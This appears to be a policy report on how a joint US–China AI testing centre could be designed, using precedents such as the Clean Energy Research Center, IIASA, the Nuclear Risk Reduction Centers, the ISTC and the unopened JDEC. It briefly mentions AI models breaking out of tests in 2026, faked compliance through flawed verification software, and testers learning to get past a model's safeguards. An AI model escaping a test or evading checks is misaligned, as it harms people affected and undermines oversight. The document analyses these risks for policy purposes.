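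Testers and people trying to copy a model both send it large numbers of prompts and save its answers, so a developer may find it hard to tell them apart. But a test can be much smaller. One with 5,000 prompts would involve about 0.03 per cent as many exchanges as Anthropic says the three companies held with Claude. A joint centre could accept a limit on prompts and leave the full transcripts on the developer's servers. An American developer would probably want these limits in writing before it gave a Chinese tester access. They would not remove the risk of copying, because testers who can see a model's hidden reasoning could learn more from each answer than an ordinary customer could.

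## The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

The United States and China have run a joint research centre before. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US–China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) in Beijing in November 2009. Its researchers, about 1,100 in all, worked on cleaner coal, cars and buildings. Each country paid for its own half. American companies worried about losing technology to their Chinese partners, as AI developers do now.

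### Equal shares, spent separately

The U.S. Department of Energy and two Chinese bodies, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Energy Administration, founded CERC through a protocol. Researchers stayed at their own institutions rather than moving to a shared laboratory, and each government ran a small secretariat to coordinate them. The US Energy Secretary and the heads of the two Chinese bodies led a steering committee that was meant to meet every year.

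The White House planned for at least $150 million in public and private money over five years, half from each country, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2009). The Department of Energy would pay only American participants and the Chinese agencies only Chinese ones, unless both sides agreed otherwise for a particular project. This parallel funding meant American officials did not have to defend sending tax money to Chinese laboratories. Both governments' contributions depended on available budgets.

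CERC divided its work among three consortia of universities, companies and government laboratories. West Virginia University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology each led half of the coal consortium. The University of Michigan and Tsinghua University led the vehicle consortium, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a centre under China's housing ministry led the one on buildings. The World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration* lists two later additions, on trucks and on the links between energy and water.

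The first three consortia had equal budgets, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's annual report for 2013–2014, so the original plan comes to about $25 million from each country for each consortium. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, estimates that companies and other partners paid roughly half of the American share. It also found that the Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million by the end of the 2015 fiscal year, including the first money for a second five-year phase. Less is public about how the Chinese government and Chinese companies divided China's half.

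### Who could own and use the results

An annex to the protocol set the basic rules for intellectual property. Each consortium then had to agree on a more detailed Technology Management Plan before its projects could begin. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on the Technology Management Plan* (2011), the coal consortium's leaders signed their plan in August 2011 and both governments endorsed it that September, nearly two years after the presidents' announcement.

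The main rules depended on who had created the technology:

| Technology | Owner | Use by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developed outside CERC ("background" property) | The original owner | Only if the owner agrees |
| Created in a joint project by one country's researchers | That country's side | Under a non-exclusive licence |
| Created in a joint project by researchers from both countries | Both sides jointly | Each side may use it in its own country |

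If researchers in Michigan invented a battery coating during a joint project, the American side would own it, and Chinese partners could seek a licence to use it. The licence would be non-exclusive, so the Americans could also license the coating to the partners' competitors. If researchers from Michigan and Tsinghua invented it together, both sides would own it and would have to agree on who could sell it in a third country such as Germany.

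Sources differ on what the licensing rule guarantees. *Intellectual Property*, a summary by the buildings consortium (CERC-BEE), says participants in both countries have a "right to obtain" a licence to the results of jointly funded projects. GAO describes only a duty to negotiate a licence in good faith, which a company can meet while asking a price its partner won't pay.

The inventor's side had to tell the other side promptly about each invention. Either side could then ask to delay publication, normally for no more than six months, to protect its rights. If the partners could not settle a dispute, an international tribunal could make a binding decision. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University specialist in Chinese energy policy, told a congressional commission that research partnerships rarely include such a provision (Lewis (2014), in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*).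 But the annex required both governments to agree before a case could go to the tribunal, so either could block it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office told GAO that Chinese law might conflict with the framework's rules on who owned improvements to licensed technology. The Department of Energy replied that its negotiators had dealt with differences between the two countries' laws when they drafted the annex.

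The plan seems to have helped in at least one negotiation. An American participant wanted to license its technology to several Chinese companies, while its Chinese partner wanted an exclusive licence. The American participant said the plan helped it get a non-exclusive deal without damaging the relationship. Representatives of eight of the 12 organisations that GAO asked about intellectual property found the plan helpful.

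### Patents, products and shared data

GAO found that CERC had produced 26 patent applications and 15 products by the end of 2015, including software to save energy in buildings. It had also held about 248 joint conferences, workshops and other meetings. GAO's table of main results has no figure for academic publications.

It is hard to tell whether these results were worth the money. The Department of Energy tracked 19 key measures but had set no targets for them, so GAO could not compare what CERC achieved with what it had intended. Officials answered that nobody can predict the results of new research. A testing centre could set targets more easily, such as how many models to assess in a year and how quickly to report on them.

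In 2014, Lewis told the commission that almost all of CERC's 88 projects were joint. But Lewis (2014) found in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* that joint activities had produced minimal intellectual property, and that few participants had tested how well the management plan worked. Lewis also warned that researchers without legal training might avoid negotiating over intellectual property altogether, even if that meant losing a valuable partnership.

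Researchers drafted CERC's first joint US–China intellectual property agreement only in 2017, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). The agreement covered an open-source online tool for checking how efficiently buildings use energy. The partners may have found it easier to agree because they already planned to let everyone use the tool.

Companies were especially reluctant to share background property, meaning intellectual property they already owned. American participants shared it with Chinese organisations in only three of more than 80 first-phase projects. Several companies told GAO that they would hesitate to share it with any possible competitor, and three also had concerns about China, such as whether its courts would protect their rights. Two companies in the vehicles consortium refused to share any intellectual property in joint research.

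The partners were more willing to exchange data. Some American and Chinese organisations shared the results of battery tests, which can take months or years because researchers must discharge each battery repeatedly. The vehicles consortium said this saved months of testing. The coal consortium used data from a Chinese power plant to model the same carbon-capture system at an American plant, and found that capture could cost significantly less than researchers had first estimated.

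American officials also told GAO that the trust built through CERC and a related climate programme had helped the presidents reach their joint climate announcement in November 2014. These officials worked for the departments that ran the programmes, and CERC's effect is hard to separate from that of the wider climate talks.

*Gains from Collaborative R&D*, a conference paper with preliminary findings, concluded that CERC had often combined the two countries' strengths but had produced less overall than expected. It named differences between the countries' intellectual-property systems as one of the largest barriers.

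### How the centre ended

In 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping extended CERC to cover 2016 to 2020, according to CERC-BEE's *U.S. President Obama and China President Xi Jinping make Joint Announcement* (2014). CERC-BEE's overview of the buildings consortium (2021) still described a ten-year initiative with more than 230 researchers. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists CERC's founding protocol as expired, but gives no date.

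The simplest explanation for CERC's end is that the second phase finished and nobody paid for a third. Politics probably contributed. In an interview for U.S.-China Nexus' *Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China* (2023), Lewis said that new climate and energy agreements with China fell to zero under the first Trump administration. But CERC continued through those years, so existing commitments survived a change of president better than plans for new ones.

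The protocol may have formally ended in November 2024, when it came due for renewal after the broader US–China science and technology agreement had lapsed. Its first ten-year term ran until November 2019, and after that it renewed automatically every five years, but only while the broader agreement was in force. The lapse can't explain why the research stopped, because the second phase had ended nearly four years before the renewal date.

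Worries about intellectual property are a less convincing explanation. They limited what companies shared, but GAO did not report any theft of technology through CERC, and the two presidents had renewed the centre despite those worries.

### The science and technology agreement

The science and technology agreement dates from January 1979, soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It sets general terms under which American agencies can sign more specific agreements with Chinese ones, as the Department of Energy did for CERC. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, and it lapsed on 27 August 2024, according to the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *A Victim of Geopolitical Tensions*.

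The governments renewed the agreement for five years on 13 December 2024. The renewal was reportedly backdated to August, which would keep the agreement in force until August 2029 unless either side ended it early. Semafor's *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations* (2024) reports that the new version sets terms for basic research. American officials said it did not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

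The agreement binds the two governments. On the American side, it applies to federal agencies that cooperate under it, possibly including the Department of Energy and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. It does not bind private universities or companies, though they must still obey export law.

An AI centre would fit badly under the new version of the agreement, which covers basic research. A study of how models represent information might qualify, but testing whether a new commercial model can break into computers probably would not. The two presidents could instead sign a separate agreement for the centre, so that its legal basis would not depend, as CERC's did, on another agreement that might lapse.

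### The Wolf Amendment

Since 2011, Congress has included a different restriction in its annual spending laws. The Wolf Amendment bars certain agencies from using their funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Recent versions apply to NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Space Council. They do not cover the Department of Energy, and CERC's research went ahead after the amendment became law.

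Congress can exempt a particular activity from the ban by law, or the agency can do so by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that the activity meets two conditions. It must pose no risk of giving China technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security, and it must not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days in advance.

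The amendment does not name CAISI, the Treasury or the State Department, so it would not stop them from working with China. It could affect Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP and has taken part in the public debate over the new US–China AI dialogue. The administration planned to move some CAISI officials to the White House, and if any of them joined OSTP, the amendment would cover their work with China too.

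GAO concluded that OSTP violated the ban when it spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials in 2011. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress cannot stop the president from using OSTP staff for diplomacy. OSTP could therefore probably join talks about a centre, but it would have a much weaker constitutional argument for paying American staff to test models in a laboratory with Chinese colleagues.

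An AI centre could avoid the Wolf Amendment by leaving the three restricted bodies out of its funding and management. Adding a third country might also help, since the amendment covers only bilateral work. But planners would have to check each year's spending law, because Congress could extend the restriction to the Commerce Department.

### What an AI centre could copy

An AI centre could copy much of CERC's funding and management. The original plan called for $15 million a year from each country, more than CAISI reportedly receives. Either side could leave CERC on 90 days' notice, but projects both sides had already approved were to continue, with funding, until their planned end. A similar rule could protect AI testers from a sudden political quarrel, but not from an export order, because CERC's protocol required each side to follow its own laws.

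American companies had a commercial reason to join CERC that American AI developers lack. According to Lewis, many invested far more than the government did, partly because official backing helped them win approval for demonstration projects in China. Anthropic and OpenAI, which stay out of the Chinese market, would gain little from Beijing's goodwill. Chinese developers seek foreign customers, so they might gain more if American testers confirmed that their models were safe.

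Sharing is also more dangerous for an AI centre than it was for CERC. An American company might have lost sales if a Chinese partner had copied its battery. But if testers at an AI centre found a way to make a model write working cyberattacks, a leak could harm hospitals and power companies in both countries, whoever owned the method. CERC's rules mainly settled who could profit from a discovery, so they would not help much in deciding which testers should be allowed to read it. A six-month delay in publication, the longest CERC allowed, might give a developer time to repair a flaw, but the centre might never be able to publish instructions for making a weapon.

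An AI centre would also need to start faster than CERC, which took 22 months to get from the presidents' announcement to a management plan endorsed by both governments. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling at the rate UK AISI measured in early 2026, it would grow about 20-fold over 22 months, and the centre's first test plan would be badly out of date. The negotiators could save time by starting with open-weight models and published software, which would leave far less intellectual property to negotiate.

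CERC's exchange of battery data is probably the best model for this work, because AI tests, like battery tests, need many repetitions. An American team and a Chinese team could each run half of the attempts on the same open-weight model and then combine their scores. Each would need less computing time, and if the two halves gave very different results, the teams would know to check their methods.

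## Research and warning centres shared by Washington and Moscow

CERC's American and Chinese researchers stayed at their own institutions. During and after the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tried closer arrangements, including a research institute where scientists from both sides worked in the same building. The table lists four of these arrangements.

| Institution | Who paid | What crossed between the sides | Outcome |
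|---|---|---|---|
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), Austria, 1972 | Equal top shares from the American and Soviet members, smaller shares from the others | Open civilian research | Survived the loss of US government money in the 1980s |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, Washington and Moscow, 1987 | Each government paid for its own | Notices about weapons, launches and exercises | Still connected, with fewer messages to send |
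| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow, agreed 1992 | Mainly the United States, the EU and Japan | Civilian research by former weapons scientists | Russia left, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), Moscow, agreed 1998 and 2000 | Equal shares, as planned | Data on missile launches, as planned | Never opened |

### An institute on neutral ground

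President Lyndon Johnson's advisers suggested an East–West institute in 1966 as one of several ways to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It would study problems that all advanced economies shared, such as pollution and traffic. The fullest account of the negotiations is McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). McDonald worked at the institute and relied mostly on American documents.

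Scientific organisations from twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in London in October 1972. It was formally non-governmental, although governments supplied most of the money. Moscow wanted East Germany to take part, but Washington did not recognise it as a state. Because the institute's members were organisations rather than states, an American academy could join alongside an East German one without either government signing anything.

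The negotiators had agreed that the American and Soviet members would each pay a third of a pooled budget, planned at $3 million, and that the ten other founders would split the last third equally, at $100,000 each. The director was American, the chairman of the council was Soviet, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. Joint control could be awkward in practice, because Howard Raiffa, the first director, needed a Soviet deputy's signature on every cheque and the two men were often in different countries. He got round this with a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation, which the council later topped up.

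The Americans first wanted the institute in London or Paris, and academics who answered their questionnaire ranked Vienna very low. The Soviet side preferred Vienna because it was neutral, close and cheap. Austria eventually won by offering a site at Laxenburg, near Vienna, that would cost much less than a French one, along with exemptions from tax and customs duties. France could have matched the exemptions only through an agreement between governments, which Washington and Bonn would not sign alongside an East German member. Austria's neutrality helped, but its money and flexible law seem to have been decisive.

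American export controls applied to the institute even though its host country was neutral. In 1970 Soviet negotiators gave the Americans a confidential paper hinting that they might join only if the institute was exempt from the US embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviet side dropped the matter. American re-export rules would also apply to the equipment of a centre in Austria or Switzerland today.

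IIASA tried to discourage spies by doing no confidential research. Raiffa went further and never locked his office. The members also agreed that publications would carry a disclaimer instead of needing each country's approval.

### Why the US government stopped paying for IIASA

The Reagan administration ended its support for IIASA after 1982. The official reasons changed as the decision moved through the government. In *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (October 1981), the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid the American dues, cited only tight budgets and other priorities. But he was responding to a classified White House memo on withdrawal, so the decision was already more than a budget matter.

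President Reagan gave more reasons in a letter to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, on 20 March 1982, now in the Reagan Library's declassified file *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* (1986). He mentioned limited funds and complained that Soviet and East European members used the institute to get more access to Western scientists, techniques and data banks than Washington would normally approve, while offering nothing comparable in return. He also cited a recent espionage case and Soviet-backed repression in Poland.

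In 1981, a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official who was IIASA's secretary, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. According to McDonald, he denied it but resigned at once to protect the institute.

Security probably mattered more than money in the American decision to withdraw from IIASA. After Congress restored the institute's funds for 1982, the administration cut them again from its next budget and added national security to its reasons. A 1986 White House memo attributes the 1982 decision to the "hostile intelligence threat" and the lack of reciprocity, and does not mention the budget. It is harder to judge whether the threat was real. Congress doubted that the facts supported the claim but deferred to the president. According to McDonald, some people who knew the classified record thought it fully justified the withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment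 to American intelligence.

Because IIASA was non-governmental, the United States could remain a member without its government's participation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership in January 1983. In its first year as a member, the Academy raised $1.15 million from private sources, or 57 per cent of the American dues. Moscow had come close to leaving, but the Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before. Britain's Royal Society left. McDonald thinks the institute would have been much less likely to survive with only American and Soviet members.

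American worries about computers returned in 1986, when the NSF proposed a $500,000 grant for IIASA projects. Intelligence analysts warned that Soviet staff might use supercomputers through the institute to obtain manufacturing know-how that the United States had tried to deny them, and that IIASA's structure made it impossible to keep the Soviet staff out. They saw one possible gain for the Americans, in theoretical mathematics, where Soviet scientists were strong. The National Security Council rejected the grant in March 1987, and later proposals took 14 to 15 months to review. An AI centre that waited that long for each approval would be testing models that their developers had long since replaced.

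IIASA addressed some of these concerns by changing its international computer connections, and in 1989 two experts from Bell Laboratories inspected its security. Washington clarified which export and re-export restrictions applied to the institute's equipment. In January 1990 the White House circulated a memo within the government, *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (1990), stating that President George H. W. Bush found IIASA's work useful. The computer measures may have helped win this support, but the Cold War was also ending.

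The institute produced respected work on energy, ecology and acid rain, and European governments used its acid rain model in treaty negotiations. But McDonald found little evidence that better understanding among its scientists systematically changed any government's policy. A joint AI centre could likewise do good research but have little influence on the officials who decide on export licences.

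### Two national centres and a link

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are much more modest. US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September 1987, and the centres opened on 1 April 1988. Each government has a centre in its own capital, and a dedicated link connects the two. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), each side staffs its centre "as it deems appropriate".

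Supporters had earlier considered a more ambitious plan, with mixed American and Soviet crews in each centre, but the governments abandoned it, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Reagan's directive on the American centre, held in the Reagan Library, also ruled out a role in managing crises and kept the existing diplomatic channels. The officers had to pass on agreed messages quickly and accurately, but did not have to judge whether the other side was telling the truth.

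The two governments agree on the scope and format of the messages, which are normally confidential. A 1987 protocol, available on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, also lets either side send other messages as a sign of goodwill. This made it easy to give the centres new tasks. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), for example, each country must give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers every year. According to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, staff at the American centre also handle notices of inspections and data on strategic weapons, and translate messages from five languages.

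The centres have probably lasted because they cost little and require little of either government. Neither has to build on the other's land, admit foreign staff or show how it collects its information. The agreement has no end date, so neither has to defend renewing it when relations are bad. Arms control treaties also gave the officers daily work. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, or almost six a day.

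Most of that traffic stopped after President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Russia ended its notices under the treaty, and the United States withheld most of its own in response. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor in force, but both governments had said they would continue to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024 Russia warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The Kremlin said the warning went through the risk reduction centre about 30 minutes before launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through nuclear risk reduction channels.

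The link therefore still worked when relations were at their worst in decades, but it could not replace the treaties under which most of its messages had been sent. The planned US–China incident channel has a similar design but is not backed by any such treaties.

### The science centre in Moscow

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad. In 1992, Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research. Donor and recipient governments both sat on its governing board, which later included a rotating member from the other former Soviet republics.

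Russia's parliament would not ratify the agreement, so the founders signed a protocol in December 1993 to apply it provisionally. The centre opened the next year and operated on this temporary basis for 18 years, according to Schweitzer (2012), its first executive director. The protocol allowed work to start, but it also left Russia's membership dependent on the president, so Dmitry Medvedev could end it by decree when he decided to leave.

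Schweitzer counts 39 countries and more than $1 billion in international contributions. The centre's annual budget exceeded $70 million in 2001, and more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part in its activities. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a specialist blog, gives a lower total of $836 million by September 2010, perhaps because it includes only project funding. Besides the three main donors, it lists Canada, South Korea, Norway, Sweden, Finland and private companies.

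The ISTC's generous exemptions from taxes and customs duties meant that donors' money went to research and not to the Russian treasury, but Russian officials came to resent the exemptions. Officials and security agencies also feared military and commercial espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. They had some reason for concern, because foreign sponsors were learning what scientists in once-secret institutes could do. A centre that tested American AI models would put Washington in Russia's position, because foreign partners could learn American companies' secrets.

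Medvedev signed the decree on 11 August 2010 without explanation. Russian officials said elsewhere that the centre had finished its job and that the country could now handle its own security. By then Russia's economy had recovered and many of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably that nobody in the Russian government still wanted responsibility for the centre. Its former patron, the atomic energy ministry, had become the state company Rosatom and was busy with commercial projects. Schweitzer is clearly attached to the centre, but he admits he had expected it to last only ten years.

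The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana in Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* records that the remaining members signed a new agreement in Astana on 9 December. The organisation survived the loss of Russia, the country it was set up to help, because it had other members and another willing host.

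### The missile-warning centre that never opened

In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning data so that a false alarm would be less likely to start a war. The two countries first tried this on a small scale from December 1999 to January 2000, when people feared that computers would fail as the year changed. *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes this temporary joint watch in Colorado, in which 18 Russian officers took part.

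Clinton and Putin signed the agreement on a permanent centre, the JDEC, in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, provided for two heads with equal rights and joint shifts of Americans and Russians. Each government would pay half the costs and keep ownership of the equipment it brought, and neither could pass the other's equipment or information to anyone else.

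Under the data rules, if American sensors detected a missile launch, the American side would report its time, place and direction, the general class of missile, and where and when it would probably land. It would not say which satellite or radar had detected the launch. Similarly, in 2024 the British and American AI institutes published scores but kept some test tasks private.

The agreement was much less complete on legal matters. It left taxes and customs duties for later and banned construction until the governments had agreed who would be liable for any damage. They planned to open the centre within a year, but these two questions stopped them from starting construction.

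The tax dispute was partly about how the two countries would split the cost of the centre. Russia wanted American contractors to pay duties and taxes on what they imported to renovate a former kindergarten outside Moscow, according to Arms Control Today's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* (2001). The agreement called for equal shares, but if each side spent $10 million and Russia charged a 20 per cent duty on the whole American half, Washington would pay $12 million and Moscow, after collecting $2 million, would in effect pay only $8 million. The two rivals did not have this problem at IIASA because the host was a third country that wanted the institute enough to give up the revenue.

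Liability was harder to settle, and lawyers from both governments were still discussing it eight years after the signing, according to a leaked US State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The Americans proposed rules from an agreement on plutonium disposal. The Russians objected that the centre would contain no nuclear material and asked what could go wrong. The Americans suggested a drunken visitor who smashed the computers, an accident in the car park, or a design fault that made a terrorist attack more damaging to the neighbours.

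By the end of the day the Russian lawyers had provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, and had accepted some protection for American officials. They would not protect American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and obey Russian law. The head of the Russian delegation said his ministry could not justify to parliament giving companies immunity. The Americans expected most of the builders to be Russian subcontractors, and both sides agreed that Russian law would apply to them, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about the American company that would manage the project.

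War broke out between Russia and Georgia six weeks later. Presidents Barack Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to work harder on the centre, but it did not open. The original agreement was due to expire after ten years, in June 2010, unless both sides extended it.

Insurance for one contractor is unlikely to have been the whole reason for the JDEC's delay. The two governments had settled liability for plutonium disposal, which was far more dangerous, and their officers had already watched for missiles together in Colorado. The governments could also announce their own launches through the risk reduction centres. Probably neither wanted the JDEC enough to compromise on a minor point. Officials argued over the unresolved details for years, and the same dispute blocked a broader system of launch notices under an agreement the two countries had signed in December 2000.

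An AI centre would need clearer rules on liability than the JDEC did, because its tests could harm people far away. If an American model broke out of a test in Geneva, as others did elsewhere in 2026, and damaged a French hospital's records, the hospital might want to sue the developer, the cloud company, the centre or both governments. The founders would have to decide in advance who would pay and which country's courts would hear the case. They would also have to settle the legal position of contractors, since the centre would probably rent computers from one company and buy testing software from another.

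Staff privileges are easier to arrange. In the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Privileges and Immunities* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, the two governments agreed to treat Americans at the JDEC as embassy technical staff if the embassy put them on its list. Foreign testers at an AI centre could get similar immunity from local courts, but it would not give them an American export licence.

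### What nuclear weapons made easier

Some of these designs worked because nuclear weapons are large, countable and owned by states. Missile silos do not move, and satellites can detect a launch within minutes. When Russia announces a launch through the risk reduction centre, American officers can check the message with their own sensors. A copy of an AI model can fit on a few disks, and satellites cannot show how many copies exist or how people are using them. An AI centre's staff would have to rely much more on records that the developers chose to provide.

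Governments also know what their own missiles are doing, because their armed forces operate them. But private companies hold most of the leading AI models, so governments would depend on those companies to report incidents, as they would with the planned US–China channel.

Diplomats agreed decades ago on what counts as a launch or a major exercise in the nuclear messages, and new missiles do not usually change those definitions. An agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities might need revision several times a year, so an AI centre would need technical staff who could update the list without renegotiating the treaty.

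The ISTC's method would be the hardest to copy. Its grants attracted Russian weapons scientists because they were poor, and most of them worked at a few known institutes. Leading AI researchers earn high salaries, and few would give up a commercial project for a modest government grant. Their work is also worth a great deal to competitors, whereas missile-launch data has little commercial value. Even if the two governments trusted each other, a joint centre would have to protect developers from their commercial rivals, which the missile-warning agreements never had to do.

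## Proposed designs for a joint centre, tested against the rules

OpenAI has called for an international AI body that includes China, and researchers have studied which parts of AI safety work rival governments could share. None of the main proposals specifies a budget, staffing or a plan for export licences. They also concentrate on American concerns, although Chinese law limits what Chinese developers and testers may share with foreigners.

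### OpenAI's international body

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump's talks with Xi Jinping began in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member. He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes.

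Linked institutes would need few licences. The IAEA, by contrast, sends inspectors of many nationalities into its members' nuclear plants. If an AI body worked that way, a Chinese inspector would eventually ask to examine a closed American model, and the developer might need a licence to allow it. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

Lehane also wanted Washington to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models in a classified setting. Foreign staff could not normally take part, so the American institute would have to decide afterwards how much to tell the other members.

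Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, developed the idea in a July article for the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports his plan for a forum that would set standards, assess what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and share the technology with members that obey its rules. Sharing the technology would give China a reason to join, since OpenAI does not offer its services there, and would also bring OpenAI customers. But Altman can't promise access, because the Commerce Department could still require licences for it. SiliconANGLE points out that developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, unlike aircraft or enrichment plants, which inspectors can examine.

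### What talks could produce first

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists five results for the two governments to seek from their September talks:

- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
- A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI.
- A regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations.
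- A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control.
- A joint statement by the two presidents.

The governments agreed to set up an incident channel and chose a month for their next exchange. Their published texts do not define a security threat or commit them to publishing research.

The working group comes closest to a joint centre. One of its tasks would be to find out what Beijing means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which the two sides would need to define before they could test anything together. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had asked for a clear line between real security threats and mere technological competition, but many capabilities are both. For example, a model that finds software flaws is a threat to hospitals and also a product that companies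 want to sell.

Publishing safety research would raise the fewest problems under export law, because published information is generally outside the EAR. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some of it even if China did not do the same, since Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. The drawback is that some safety methods also make models more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves both its behaviour and its performance.

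The Sandia report of 2025, which reviews American and Chinese policies, is also mainly about talks. Camp and Bachman count eight unofficial US–China dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models. Most participants had a background in foreign policy or the military, so the report recommends inviting more engineers and companies. It suggests Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center as an organiser. That centre has worked on science diplomacy since 1994 and brought American and Russian scientists together on arms control. Chinese officials may doubt its neutrality, though, because it belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

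### Two studies of where rivals could work together

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

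They found strong overlap on making AI systems reliable and on telling users how those systems work. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cyber security, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It was weak on privacy and legal liability.

The moderate ratings don't reflect an important difference in what Chinese and American evaluators test. A leading Chinese test set treats hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American evaluators measure how much more a person could do with a model than with a search engine. A model that refused every question about nerve agents would pass a test of forbidden content, but an American evaluator would switch off the refusals and test what hazardous information the model could provide.

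The American half of this evidence is weaker now. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. Similar wording also doesn't show that either government would let the other watch its tests. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss security-related tests with each other and leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies.

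*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work would be safe. It considers four risks of cooperation: making dangerous AI more capable everywhere, helping the rival in particular, exposing other secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do harm. It assesses these risks in four areas of work through reasoning and historical comparison, without experiments.

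| Area of work | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the rules to its own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | Harder |
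| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model | Testers learn how to get more out of dangerous models | Harder |

A joint testing centre would therefore do mostly the harder kinds of work. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that governments should avoid such work, and they note that risk varies widely within each area. For example, jointly testing whether a model invents facts is much less risky than jointly testing whether it can attack a power grid. Even in verification, a partner could build a hidden flaw into the checking software and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find its faults.

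Academics already cooperate without a centre. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign author.

### What each exchange reveals

A centre could exchange anything from vocabulary to a complete model, and the risk grows roughly in that order.

| What the centre exchanges | What a rival could learn from it |
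|---|---|
| Risk terms | Which dangers the other side takes seriously |
| Test methods | How to get the best performance out of a model |
| Test questions | What the other side fears, and what to train a model to pass |
| Results | What a model can do, and where its safeguards are weak |
| Incident reports | Which systems failed, and how quickly their owners noticed |
| Access to a model | How to get past its safeguards, and answers to train another model on |
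| Weights | The whole model, which the recipient can keep and alter |

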